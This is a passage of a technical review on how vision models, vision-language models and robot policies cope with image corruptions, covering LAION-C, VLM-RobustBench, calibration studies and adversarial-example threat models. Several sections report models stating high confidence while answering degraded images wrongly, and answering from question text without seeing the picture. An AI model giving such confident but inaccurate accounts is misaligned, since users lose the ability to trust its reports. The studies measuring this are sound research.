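| Geometric Shapes | covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on small pieces of other photographs | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance Checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid | ±50 grey levels | ±150 to 255 |

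Even at level 1, Geometric Shapes and Stickers hide about 62% and 66% of the object, respectively. At level 5, both hide more than 90%.

The team applied the distortions to 273 ImageNet validation photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, producing 131,040 test pictures. They set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer did no better than chance, about 6%.

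### How new are the distortions?

*LAION-C* offers three kinds of evidence that its distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. The first is the search of LAION-400M, which shows that ImageNet-C's corruptions are common online but not that the new ones are absent. The code for the Glitched distortion was inspired by a public program for making glitch effects, so some pictures of this kind are probably online.

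The second argument is that LAION-C is harder. Most models did well on a version of ImageNet-C that the team made with the same 16 classes, but their scores on LAION-C were lower and more varied. This argument is close to circular, because the team had chosen distortions that models found hard and then adjusted the levels so that the hardest caused near-total failure. Very heavy Gaussian noise would also be hard, even for a model that had seen plenty of noise.

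The third compares image features. The team passed pictures through a CLIP network, which summarises each one as a list of numbers, and compared the summaries of whole collections using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average summaries of two collections, and the matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the summaries vary around those averages, the distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^{1/2}),

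where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. It is zero when the averages and the variation both match. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This is the best of the three, because it doesn't depend on whether models get the labels right. But part of each distance must come from the subjects of the photographs, since the mix of objects in ImageNet differs from that on the web at large. Stronger damage of a familiar kind could also move the features further. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar than blur or JPEG compression, but doesn't show that they are completely new.

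### Can a network solve the task at all?

To check that the distorted pictures can still be recognised, the team fine-tuned ViT-H, a very large vision transformer, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs given the same six distortions. The model had already been trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet.

| Test pictures, 16 classes | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
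|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Most of the pictures evidently still contained enough information. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19% to 90%. The strongest Mosaic was harder, and accuracy there rose only from 15% to 48%. (The paper also breaks down Stickers and Geometric Shapes by level, but those figures don't average to the ones in the table.)

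The fine-tuned network may rely on cues that no person would notice. The test therefore shows that a network can solve most of the task after fine-tuning, but this is no reason to expect the same without fine-tuning. The team asks others not to train on LAION-C, because that would make it as familiar as ImageNet-C.

### How the models scored

The team tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models that answer in text, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows some of them. The last two columns are averages over three distortions each. The first of these columns averages Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, which break up the whole picture. The second averages Checkerboard, Shapes and Stickers, which cover parts of the picture or change its brightness.

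| | Clean ImageNet, 1,000 classes | LAION-C, 16 classes | Breaking up | Covering or brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, giant | 89.8% | 67.5% | 57.7% | 77.2% |
| EVA-02, large | 90.1% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 70.2% |
| ViT-L, CLIP data from OpenAI | 88.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% | 58.8% |
| ViT-H, LAION data | 88.6% | 57.3% | 55.4% | 59.1% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k data | 85.5% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 43.8% |
| ViT-B, LAION data | 85.4% | 36.4% | 35.9% | 36.9% |
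| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 19.9% | 22.5% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% | 51.1% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% |
| Best person | – | 55.2% | 64.0% | 46.5% |
| Average person | – | 47.0% | 55.1% | 38.8% |

The first column comes from a much harder task with 1,000 classes, so it is the wrong baseline for measuring how much the distortions lower accuracy. With 16 classes, ViT-H gets 99.8% of the undistorted pictures right, so its accuracy falls by about 42 percentage points, not the 31 you would get by using the first column.

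The large web-trained models did far better than ResNet-50, which was trained only on ImageNet. These distortions are rare online, so seeing them in training is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The progress on ImageNet-C therefore seems to reflect at least some real generalisation.

Training on web images doesn't guarantee a good score, however. A ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, beat a ViT-B trained on LAION by almost 11 points. The comparison is imperfect because the ImageNet-21k network uses 16-pixel patches and the LAION network uses 32-pixel patches. But the ImageNet-21k network also beat a base-sized ConvNeXt trained on LAION, which scored 42.3%. Network size and design probably account for a good part of the biggest models' lead.

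*LAION-C* also presents the benchmark as better at separating models. Across nine LAION-trained models and all levels, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks. Much of that spread must come from the distortions and levels rather than the models, because the four LAION-trained models with published averages range from 36% to 57%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

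### Comparison with people

Nineteen students each classified 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 answers. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, much longer than the 200 milliseconds used in earlier laboratory studies, and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised beforehand on different distortions and could earn a small bonus for high accuracy.

Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six students saw each one. The "best person" in the table therefore combines the best result for each distortion, from more than one student. Each of these results comes from one student who classified 300 pictures, so a score of 55% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

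On the three distortions that break up the picture, the best people scored 64.0% and the best model 63.3%. People beat every model on the strongest Vertical Lines distortion. The models' overall lead comes from the other three distortions, where the giant EVA model scored 77.2% and the best people 46.5%.

EVA's training may explain some of this lead. It included masked image modelling, in which a network learns to predict hidden patches of a picture. That is fairly good preparation for classifying a photograph covered in stickers. Among the 16 vision models with published scores, the four trained this way took the top four places on Stickers, with 35% to 53%, while the next best scored 25%.

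But two of those four, the BEiT-v2 models, got less than 12% right on Geometric Shapes, so masked training doesn't help with every kind of obstruction. The team also suspects that the best models use bits of background visible between the stickers. This would help when the object is almost entirely hidden, but it could mislead a model when the object appears in an unusual place.

Error consistency (κ) between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's text, and from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a figure caption. The team concludes that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. That may be right, but only one person saw each picture, so the experiment couldn't measure how often two people make the same mistakes on these distortions. In the earlier experiments, κ between two people was 0.33 to 0.43, so a model that reaches 0.4 with a person may match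 that person's errors about as well as another person would.

### What artificial distortions say about everyday ones

The team intends LAION-C as a stand-in for damage that nobody has anticipated, so it makes sense to avoid common distortions. Few users will ever need to classify a photograph made of vertical strokes, for example.

When we can anticipate the damage, it helps if a model has trained on images damaged in the same way. Someone who wants to identify animals in blurred pictures from a wildlife camera needs a model that is accurate on blurred pictures, whether it generalised from sharp photographs or saw millions of blurred ones. A high ImageNet-C score is still useful evidence of that accuracy, although testing on pictures from the actual camera would be better.

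The two benchmarks also rank models in a fairly similar way. The team compared the rankings of 40 models that had scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The result was 0.66. If there were no ties, the two benchmarks ranked 83% of model pairs in the same order. So a model that does well on LAION-C will usually do well on ImageNet-C too, perhaps mostly because larger and better-trained models do well on most tests. The average score on LAION-C doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose to blur or compression, so we have to test those directly.

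### Ordinary edits and image embeddings

Two studies from 2026 show that models trained on huge image collections still lose accuracy when images have everyday damage. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, learned from 142 million unlabelled images. CLIP and DINOv2 models turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for classification and many other tasks. An edit that changes the embedding can affect all those tasks.

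Liu and colleagues applied nine kinds of edit at several strengths and measured how far the embeddings spread. If x₁ to x_n are the original image and its edited versions, and f(x) is the embedding, scaled to length 1, their measure is

r = min over c of max over i of ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖.

This is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. The radius is 0 if the edits change nothing and 1 if the embeddings spread evenly in all directions. For two vision transformers of the same size, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.084 for CLIP and 0.038 for DINOv2. Under defocus blur, CLIP had the smaller radius, 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINOv2. Within the CLIP family, vision transformers were more stable than convolutional networks.

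They then measured accuracy on ImageNet. The "Unedited" row shows ordinary top-1 accuracy, and each of the other rows is an average over five fairly mild strengths of an edit. JPEG quality ranged from 30 to 70, and the σ of the noise ranged from about 5 to 26 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Edit | CLIP, ViT-L | DINOv2, giant |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% |
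| JPEG | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

CLIP classified images without any labelled examples, by choosing the class name whose text embedding was closest to the image's. DINOv2 had an extra layer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and this DINOv2 model is almost four times as large as the CLIP model. Any of these differences may explain DINOv2's smaller losses.

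Liu and colleagues call the models generally non-robust, which seems too harsh for losses of this size on ImageNet. The losses were larger on a set of food photographs, where CLIP lost 12.7 points with frost and 10.3 with defocus blur. CLIP lost 3.3 points at JPEG qualities where Dodge and Karam had seen no significant loss in 2016. They might have missed such a small drop, but training on web images has clearly not made compression harmless.

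Edits with a larger average radius also caused larger losses of accuracy, with correlations of about 0.9 across the nine edits. Someone with unlabeled photographs could therefore estimate which kinds of damage will reduce accuracy most by editing the photographs and comparing the embeddings.

A stable embedding isn't necessarily a good one, though. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model f into a new model f′ by minimising

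−cos(f′(x), f′(x_edited)) − λ cos(f(x), f′(x)),

averaged over 20,000 images. Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The first term rewards the new model for giving an image and its JPEG-compressed copy similar embeddings. The second keeps it close to the original model, and λ sets how much this matters. With λ = 0, the embeddings hardly moved under compression, but accuracy on unedited images fell to 0.16%, almost the same as guessing. The model had apparently learned to give very different images nearly the same embedding. With λ = 1, the embeddings became somewhat more stable and accuracy stayed at 68.0%.

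### CLIP under heavy noise

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three concept bottleneck models on images with much stronger damage than Liu and colleagues' mild edits. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for named concepts, such as parts or colours, and then uses those scores to choose a class, so people can see which concepts led to the choice. All three models took their input from the same CLIP network.

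They used four corruptions from ImageNet-C and six that imitate faulty or obstructed sensors. The table shows results at the highest severity for the model with the highest accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs (75.5%). Similarity is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the clean and corrupted image.

| Corruption | PSNR | Similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 13.4 dB | 0.59 | 9% |
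| Motion blur | 18.0 dB | 0.68 | 20% |
| Random dead pixels | 12.8 dB | 0.67 | 30% |
| JPEG | 24.7 dB | 0.74 | 34% |
| Fog | 12.2 dB | 0.75 | 36% |
| Missing rows and columns | 12.3 dB | 0.77 | 43% |
| One large masked patch | 11.8 dB | 0.81 | 54% |

Gaussian noise did the most harm to all three models, although the masked patch changed the pixel values more. Noise is surely more common online than missing rows of pixels, so a model that has seen a kind of damage in training can't necessarily handle it at high strength. Web images this noisy are probably rare.

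The accuracies in the table are for the concept model, not CLIP itself. For CLIP, the study gives only averages over the ten corruptions at severity 3. When CLIP was used without labelled examples, its accuracy fell from 68.3% to 50.7%. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings of clean images fell from 79.7% to 56.7%.

Most of the damage must already be present in the embedding, because the linear classifier, which uses no concepts, lost 23 points, about as many as the three concept models (22 to 25). Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the embedding's direction survives corruption fairly well and that the main change is in the concept scores, whose order gets scrambled. But a similarity of 0.59 may reflect a larger change than it seems to, since CLIP tends to give even unrelated photographs broadly similar embeddings.

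In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested many ways of finding the direction in which a corruption shifts embeddings and removing it. They used ten ImageNet classes and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Most of the methods detected shot noise and glass blur perfectly from the embedding, but the best of them recovered only about 7% of the accuracy lost to shot noise and 19% of that lost to glass blur. This suggests that noise doesn't simply push every embedding in the same direction. A system built on such embeddings could warn its user that a picture is noisy, even when it can't undo the harm.

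## Vision-language models on degraded images

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. It relies on image embeddings, which blur and noise distort. Two such models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got about half of LAION-C's artificially distorted images right. Testing these models on everyday corruptions is harder than testing a classifier, because a language model can often guess the answer from the question.

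### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, produces a list of numbers for each patch of the picture. A small network called the projector converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted lists together with the question and writes its answer.

Software usually resizes a picture before the encoder processes it, which changes the strength of the corruption, as it did in the blur tests of VGG-16. Some models have a fixed input size, while others, such as Qwen2.5-VL, cut a large picture into more patches, so the same photograph can be much more corrupted in one model's input than in another's.

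Image degradation affects the output of the encoder and then the projector. The language model may compensate by using the question, the visible parts of the image or general knowledge. It may also produce a plausible answer that has little to do with the image.

### Answering without the picture

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) describes a test of vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scientific figures with only selected parts blurred. The best models lost about 8 to 10 points when the context didn't supply the missing information, but only 1 to 3 when they could infer it.

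Guessing of this kind is useful, but it can hide a complete failure of vision. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the model GLM-5.3 scored 62.7% on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures, and still scored 41.3% with extreme noise. The noise had σ = 1.0, apparently on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Very little of the picture can have survived, so the model probably got most of those correct answers from the text of the questions.

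Relying on text is also risky when the text is wrong. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) reports that when four open models received misleading documents along with blurred pictures, their accuracy fell from above 92% on clean inputs to between 41% and 60%. For every model, blur and misleading documents together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

One remedy is to remove the questions that a model can answer without the picture. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, replaced each picture with a white canvas and dropped every question that any of their four models still answered correctly. They also excluded yes/no and either/or questions, leaving 6,979 of the original 10,700.

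### VLM-RobustBench

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) kept such questions in *VLM-RobustBench* but measured how much the pictures contributed. They tested 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They altered the pictures in 49 ways, 42 of which had three levels of severity. The other seven, such as flipping the picture, were either on or off, for a total of 133 settings.

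The evaluation used 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly requires looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning and offers ten options per question. The main results cover nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning.

A model's visual gain is the accuracy it owes to the picture:

VG = accuracy with the clean picture − accuracy with no picture.

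The relative corruption error is the share of this gain that a corruption removes:

RCE = 100% × (clean accuracy − accuracy under the corruption) / VG.

This differs from ImageNet-C's relative corruption error, which compares a network's losses with AlexNet's.

Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scored 90.2% on MMBench with a visual gain of 48.2 points, so it must have scored 42.0% without pictures. The worst alteration lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, which gives an RCE of 30.2/48.2, or 63%. Its average RCE over all 133 settings was only 5.2%, or about 2.5 points of accuracy. On MMMU-Pro its visual gain was just 11.4 points, so the worst alteration, which lowered accuracy by about 9 points, removed almost 80% of that gain.

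RCE becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B had an RCE above 100% for two alterations, which Saxena and colleagues call "truly adversarial". But one of them lowered accuracy by 7.4 points against a visual gain of 7.1, a difference of about two questions out of 532. The model's average RCE was negative, meaning that damaged pictures slightly improved accuracy on average, which is also most likely due to chance.

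The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two of the families lost on MMBench.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL: low | Medium | High | InternVL3.5: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
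| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| JPEG | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

On MMBench, upsampling hurt every model the most, lowering scores by up to 34 points, while JPEG compression had almost no effect. Shot noise did little harm to the Qwen models at low and medium severity, but at high severity the InternVL models lost more than twice as many points as the Qwen models. Model size didn't explain such differences. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower average RCE on MMBench than the 14-billion-parameter InternVL model (3.9% against 6.0%).

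Glass blur at its lowest severity lowered the nine models' scores by an average of 8.1 points, while darkening at its highest severity lowered them by 1.6. (Another table in the paper lists a 4.0-point drop for darkening in the Qwen family, which is hard to reconcile with that average.) Saxena and colleagues conclude that models tolerate changes in light and colour but are fragile when the picture's spatial structure is disturbed. They suspect, but didn't test, that shifted pixels and resizing produce patches unlike those the encoder learned from.

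Writing out their reasoning didn't protect the models from image degradation either. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher on MMMU-Pro than the direct version (50.0% compared with 35.2%), but it lost up to 23.1 points on degraded images, while the direct version lost at most 9. It may have lost more because it made better use of the pictures.

### Problems with the severity comparison

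Saxena and colleagues set severity levels by appearance, separately for each alteration, so the levels are not comparable between alterations, just as in ImageNet-C. A dark photograph can also keep nearly all its edges. This helps explain the contrast between glass blur and darkening.

Glass blur is also odd because it did less harm as its severity rose. The usual implementation swaps nearby pixels and then smooths the result. VLM-RobustBench lists only one setting for it, the width of the smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3 pixels. The "low" version may therefore leave the scrambling most visible and be the harshest of the three.

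The upsampling result also needs an explanation. Enlarging a picture with ordinary interpolation loses almost no information, yet upsampling removed about two thirds of the visual gain on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues give the scale factors (1.5, 3 and 6) but describe the operation only as "interpolation". If their program cropped the enlarged picture back to its original size, for instance, most of the scene would be gone. Until someone checks whether the program did more than enlarge the images, the 34 points are weak evidence about what happens when a website only enlarges an image.

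Some alterations can change the correct answer. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting the colours by 10.1, and mirroring by 6.9. But the questions and answers stayed the same, even where the alteration made an answer wrong. Mirroring a picture, for example, changes which object is on the left. Part of this loss therefore shouldn't count as model error.

Saxena and colleagues also report that the loss did not grow steadily with severity in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reversals are real because every model was given the same damaged pictures. This rules out chance differences in the damage between models, but the results could still depend on which questions were chosen. Most losses at low severity were one point or less, and one point on MMMU-Pro is about five questions, so many of the reversals could disappear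 with a different sample of questions.

### Has the order of difficulty changed since 2016?

Dodge and Karam found that blur and noise did great harm to image classifiers and that compression did little. The finding about compression holds up well. The harshest JPEG setting in VLM-RobustBench is quality 20, the mildest that Dodge and Karam tested, and it did little harm in both experiments.

The results for blur and noise are harder to compare. The strongest Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench has a σ of about 26 on the 0–255 scale, compared with up to 100 in the 2016 experiment. The strongest Gaussian blur has a radius of 2.5 pixels, compared with a σ of up to 9 in 2016. Modern models may well tolerate blur and noise better, but these settings cover only the mild end of the range where the older networks failed.

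The tasks also differ, since telling ImageNet's similar classes apart takes fine detail, whereas a question about a picture's general style or setting takes much less. The two most harmful alterations in VLM-RobustBench, upsampling and elastic distortion, were not in the 2016 experiment. Because of these differences, the VLM-RobustBench ranking doesn't contradict the 2016 one.

When a task requires fine detail, blur again does more harm than JPEG compression. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) tested models that operate the buttons and menus of household devices. Gemini-3-Flash succeeded in 55.0% of the tasks with clean pictures and 51.1% with JPEG quality 20, but only 38.5% with a Gaussian blur of σ = 5, which destroys small icons and labels.

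### Commercial models of 2026

VLM-RobustBench includes no commercial models. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked ten hosted models geometry and physics questions about computer-drawn scenes, then repeated the questions with Gaussian noise added to the images. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | No noise | σ = 15 | σ = 25 | σ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
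| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 47.1% |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 36.8% | 35.7% | 34.4% |

Claude Opus 5 had the largest loss of the ten models, at 6.1 points, and the loss is probably real because its accuracy fell at every step. Gemini 3.8 Flash was practically unaffected. These losses are small for noise of this strength, but the test is mild because drawn scenes have clean shapes and strong edges, which noise hides last. Several of the weaker models also had little accuracy to lose, since they scored not far above what they would get by always giving the most common answer.

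In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), models had to transcribe diagrams exactly. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 167 of 170 right both from clean files and with a blur of σ = 3. It got 153 right at JPEG quality 30 but 160 at quality 10, even though quality 10 is much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear loss at either quality.

*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) applied blur and noise to pictures shown to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026. However, it tested whether a model's answers follow a surprising picture or the model's prior expectations, rather than ordinary accuracy. No full corruption benchmark seems to exist yet for the strongest models of late 2026. The narrower tests give reason to expect good results under moderate noise and compression, but they provide much less evidence about strong blur, bad weather or several corruptions at once.

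### Small models for phones and other devices

A phone or camera can't run a very large model, so developers use smaller ones or store the weights with fewer bits. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared the half-billion-parameter SmolVLM2-500M with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, compressed to 4 bits per weight. When Erol blurred 100 pictures that both models had got right, each model still got 97 right.

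A tie at three errors each is weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for each loss runs from 0 to 7 points. The blur was also weaker than its stated σ of 2, because Erol's filter was only 5 pixels wide, which cut off much of the bell curve and left an effective σ of about 1.3.

Erol also ran the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. It got 97 of the same pictures right both with and without blur, and Erol takes this as a sign that the 4-bit compression made the model more sensitive to blur. But the way Erol chose the pictures could produce this difference by itself. They were all pictures the 4-bit model got right, so it started at 100% and any change in its answers could only lower its score, while the 16-bit model started at 97% and could gain as well as lose.

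### Do models know when a picture is bad?

Users would at least have a warning if a model became less confident as its images got worse. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence as a percentage with each answer. They used 36 easy questions and 29 hard ones, with Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities.

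They scored the models by the expected calibration error. To compute it, we sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. A model that is right 70% of the time when it says "70%" has an error of zero.

All three models were overconfident, and their stated confidence was mostly 80% or more. As the corruption grew stronger, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the calibration error rose. In one example, GPT-4V correctly found a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With level-2 noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

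The models sometimes refused to answer, which is reasonable when the picture is unreadable. Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of the accuracy figures, so a model that refused often could look better calibrated than one that tried to answer. The models were more likely to recognise heavy blur as damage than they were to recognise noise as damage, and they occasionally mistook noise for a pointillist painting. The differences between the three models are uncertain because there were so few questions, but the overconfidence was consistent.

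Confidence calculated from a model's word probabilities can be just as uninformative. In Erol's tests on clean images, the 4-bit Qwen model averaged 0.999 confidence on 2,000 questions but answered only 55.6% correctly. All its answers fell into the highest-confidence group, so its calibration error was 0.999 − 0.556, or 0.443. No confidence threshold could separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. Erol notes that very short answers may push this kind of confidence towards 1.

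Newer models are better at predicting how corruption affects their overall accuracy. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) describes a test in which models saw three sample questions with degraded pictures and predicted their own accuracy on such questions. Nearly all expected blur to lower their accuracy, but most overestimated the drop, often predicting zero accuracy. The predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 2 and 3 points further from the truth than the study's reference, compared with an average of 15 points for the open models. Predicting average accuracy is easier than recognizing which answers are wrong, so these results don't show that the models would warn users about those answers.

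A model's internal values could also help predict when it will fail. Vo and colleagues blurred, compressed and otherwise degraded pictures until a model no longer recognised the object, then trained small classifiers on its internal values to predict such failures before it answered. They used these predictions, along with similar ones for missing knowledge, to choose a remedy for each question, such as repairing the image or supplying a fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points in this first trial, but they had degraded the images themselves.

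### When the output is an action

Some models output a robot's movements instead of words. Errors matter more for these models because a task takes many steps. If a robot had to get 20 decisions right, with a 98% chance on each, it would succeed 67% of the time. At 90% per decision, it would succeed only 12% of the time. Real robots can correct some of their mistakes, but a moderate loss of vision can still make most attempts fail.

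In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five such models, called policies, on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They used corruptions from the ImageNet-C family at severities 3 to 5. The table shows success rates for the group of tasks that varies the objects. StableVLA is their own policy.

| Policy | Clean | Gaussian blur, level 3 | Gaussian blur, level 5 | Gaussian noise, level 5 | JPEG, level 5 |
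|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% | 53.0% | 4.6% | 21.2% | 91.8% |
| OpenPi-0.5 | 99.4% | 88.8% | 0.0% | 58.4% | 99.0% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 96.8% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| StableVLA | 98.8% | 84.4% | 2.4% | 64.8% | 97.4% |

Compression again did little harm, except to OpenVLA. Under the strongest blur, level 5, all five policies failed almost every time, including two that had succeeded in more than 80% of attempts at level 3. Blur of this strength did less harm in some other tasks. In the group that varies the goal, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 48.0% of attempts and StableVLA in 42.6%, but OpenPi-0.5 succeeded in only 1.6% and OpenVLA in none.

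StableVLA has the same basic design as VLA-Adapter but a different projector, which Fu and colleagues suspect is where much of the damage gets through. They added a second path that compares the channels, meaning the positions in each patch's list of numbers. If G measures how strongly two channels vary together across the picture, the path weights their connection by

A = 1 / (1 + exp(−τG)),

where τ is learned. The idea is that useful features vary together while noise varies independently, so the noise gets a low weight. By this formula, however, two unrelated channels (G = 0) still get a weight of 0.5, not zero, so the explanation is incomplete even if the method works.

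StableVLA seems to handle corrupted images better than VLA-Adapter, even though it had no training on these corruptions. Averaged over all corruptions at level 5, its success rate in the object tasks was 70.2%, compared with 29.3% for VLA-Adapter. OpenPi-0.5 reached 76.4% in the same tasks, so StableVLA's lead over larger policies depends on the task.

Fu and colleagues also tested three policies on a real two-armed robot. They added noise and blur to the camera images, and in other trials they smeared oil on the lens or covered it with plastic. They report how far each policy's score fell below its clean score, and StableVLA's fell the least. The table gives the success rates calculated from these drops, averaged over four tasks.

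| Policy | Clean | Noise | Blur | Oil on the lens | Plastic cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (OpenPi-0.5) | 82.5% | 20.8% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 57.5% | 7.6% | 23.3% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| StableVLA | 60.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 47.5% |

StableVLA did much better than VLA-Adapter, which is the fairest comparison. But π0.5 succeeded more often than StableVLA under everything except noise, because it started with a much higher success rate. Each policy had only ten attempts per task in each condition, so the 12.5-point gap with oil on the lens is five successes out of 40. Even so, someone choosing a policy for a dirty workshop would have no reason here to prefer StableVLA just because its success rate fell less.

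## Random noise against worst-case perturbations

The robots in the StableVLA tests failed because of blur, noise and dirt that nobody had tailored to their networks. Much robustness research has instead studied worst-case perturbations, which an attacker computes for a specific network. Dodge and Karam doubted in 2016 that these perturbations deserved so much attention. They wrote that such carefully chosen noise is unlikely to occur in practice, and that damage from cameras, transmission and storage is much more likely.

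### What real attackers do

That argument is about how often attacks happen, whereas *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) considers what attackers do. In the standard research setting, the attacker receives a random photograph that the classifier labels correctly and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who face these restrictions and concluded that the setting matches no specific security concern.

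They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes nobody can detect | the standard research setting |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | a pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks or sounds genuine | a voicemail that gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Anything that contains the required content | malware, which must still do its job |
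| Anything at all | a voice assistant with nobody listening nearby |

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers want to see the fight and don't mind obvious changes to the video, so the pirate has no reason to hide them. Gilmer and colleagues report that pirates crop the picture or film a television screen.

Cropping and re-filming are close to everyday corruptions, and saving a picture again as an ordinary JPEG is an everyday corruption. Re-saving was enough to get nearly all generated images past most of the detectors that Li, Yan and colleagues tested. A classifier that handles corruption badly is therefore also easy to attack, even for people who know nothing about neural networks.

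This supports only part of what Dodge and Karam claimed. Gilmer and colleagues take attackers seriously, but complain that researchers defend against the wrong ones.

### The case for testing the worst case

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to test the worst case. The first is that some people benefit when a classifier fails, such as those trying to get a nude picture past a filter, an advertisement past an ad blocker or a malicious file past a virus scanner. If a filter fails on one picture in a million, ordinary users will hardly ever notice, but an attacker chooses the input and can search for that picture, then use it every day.

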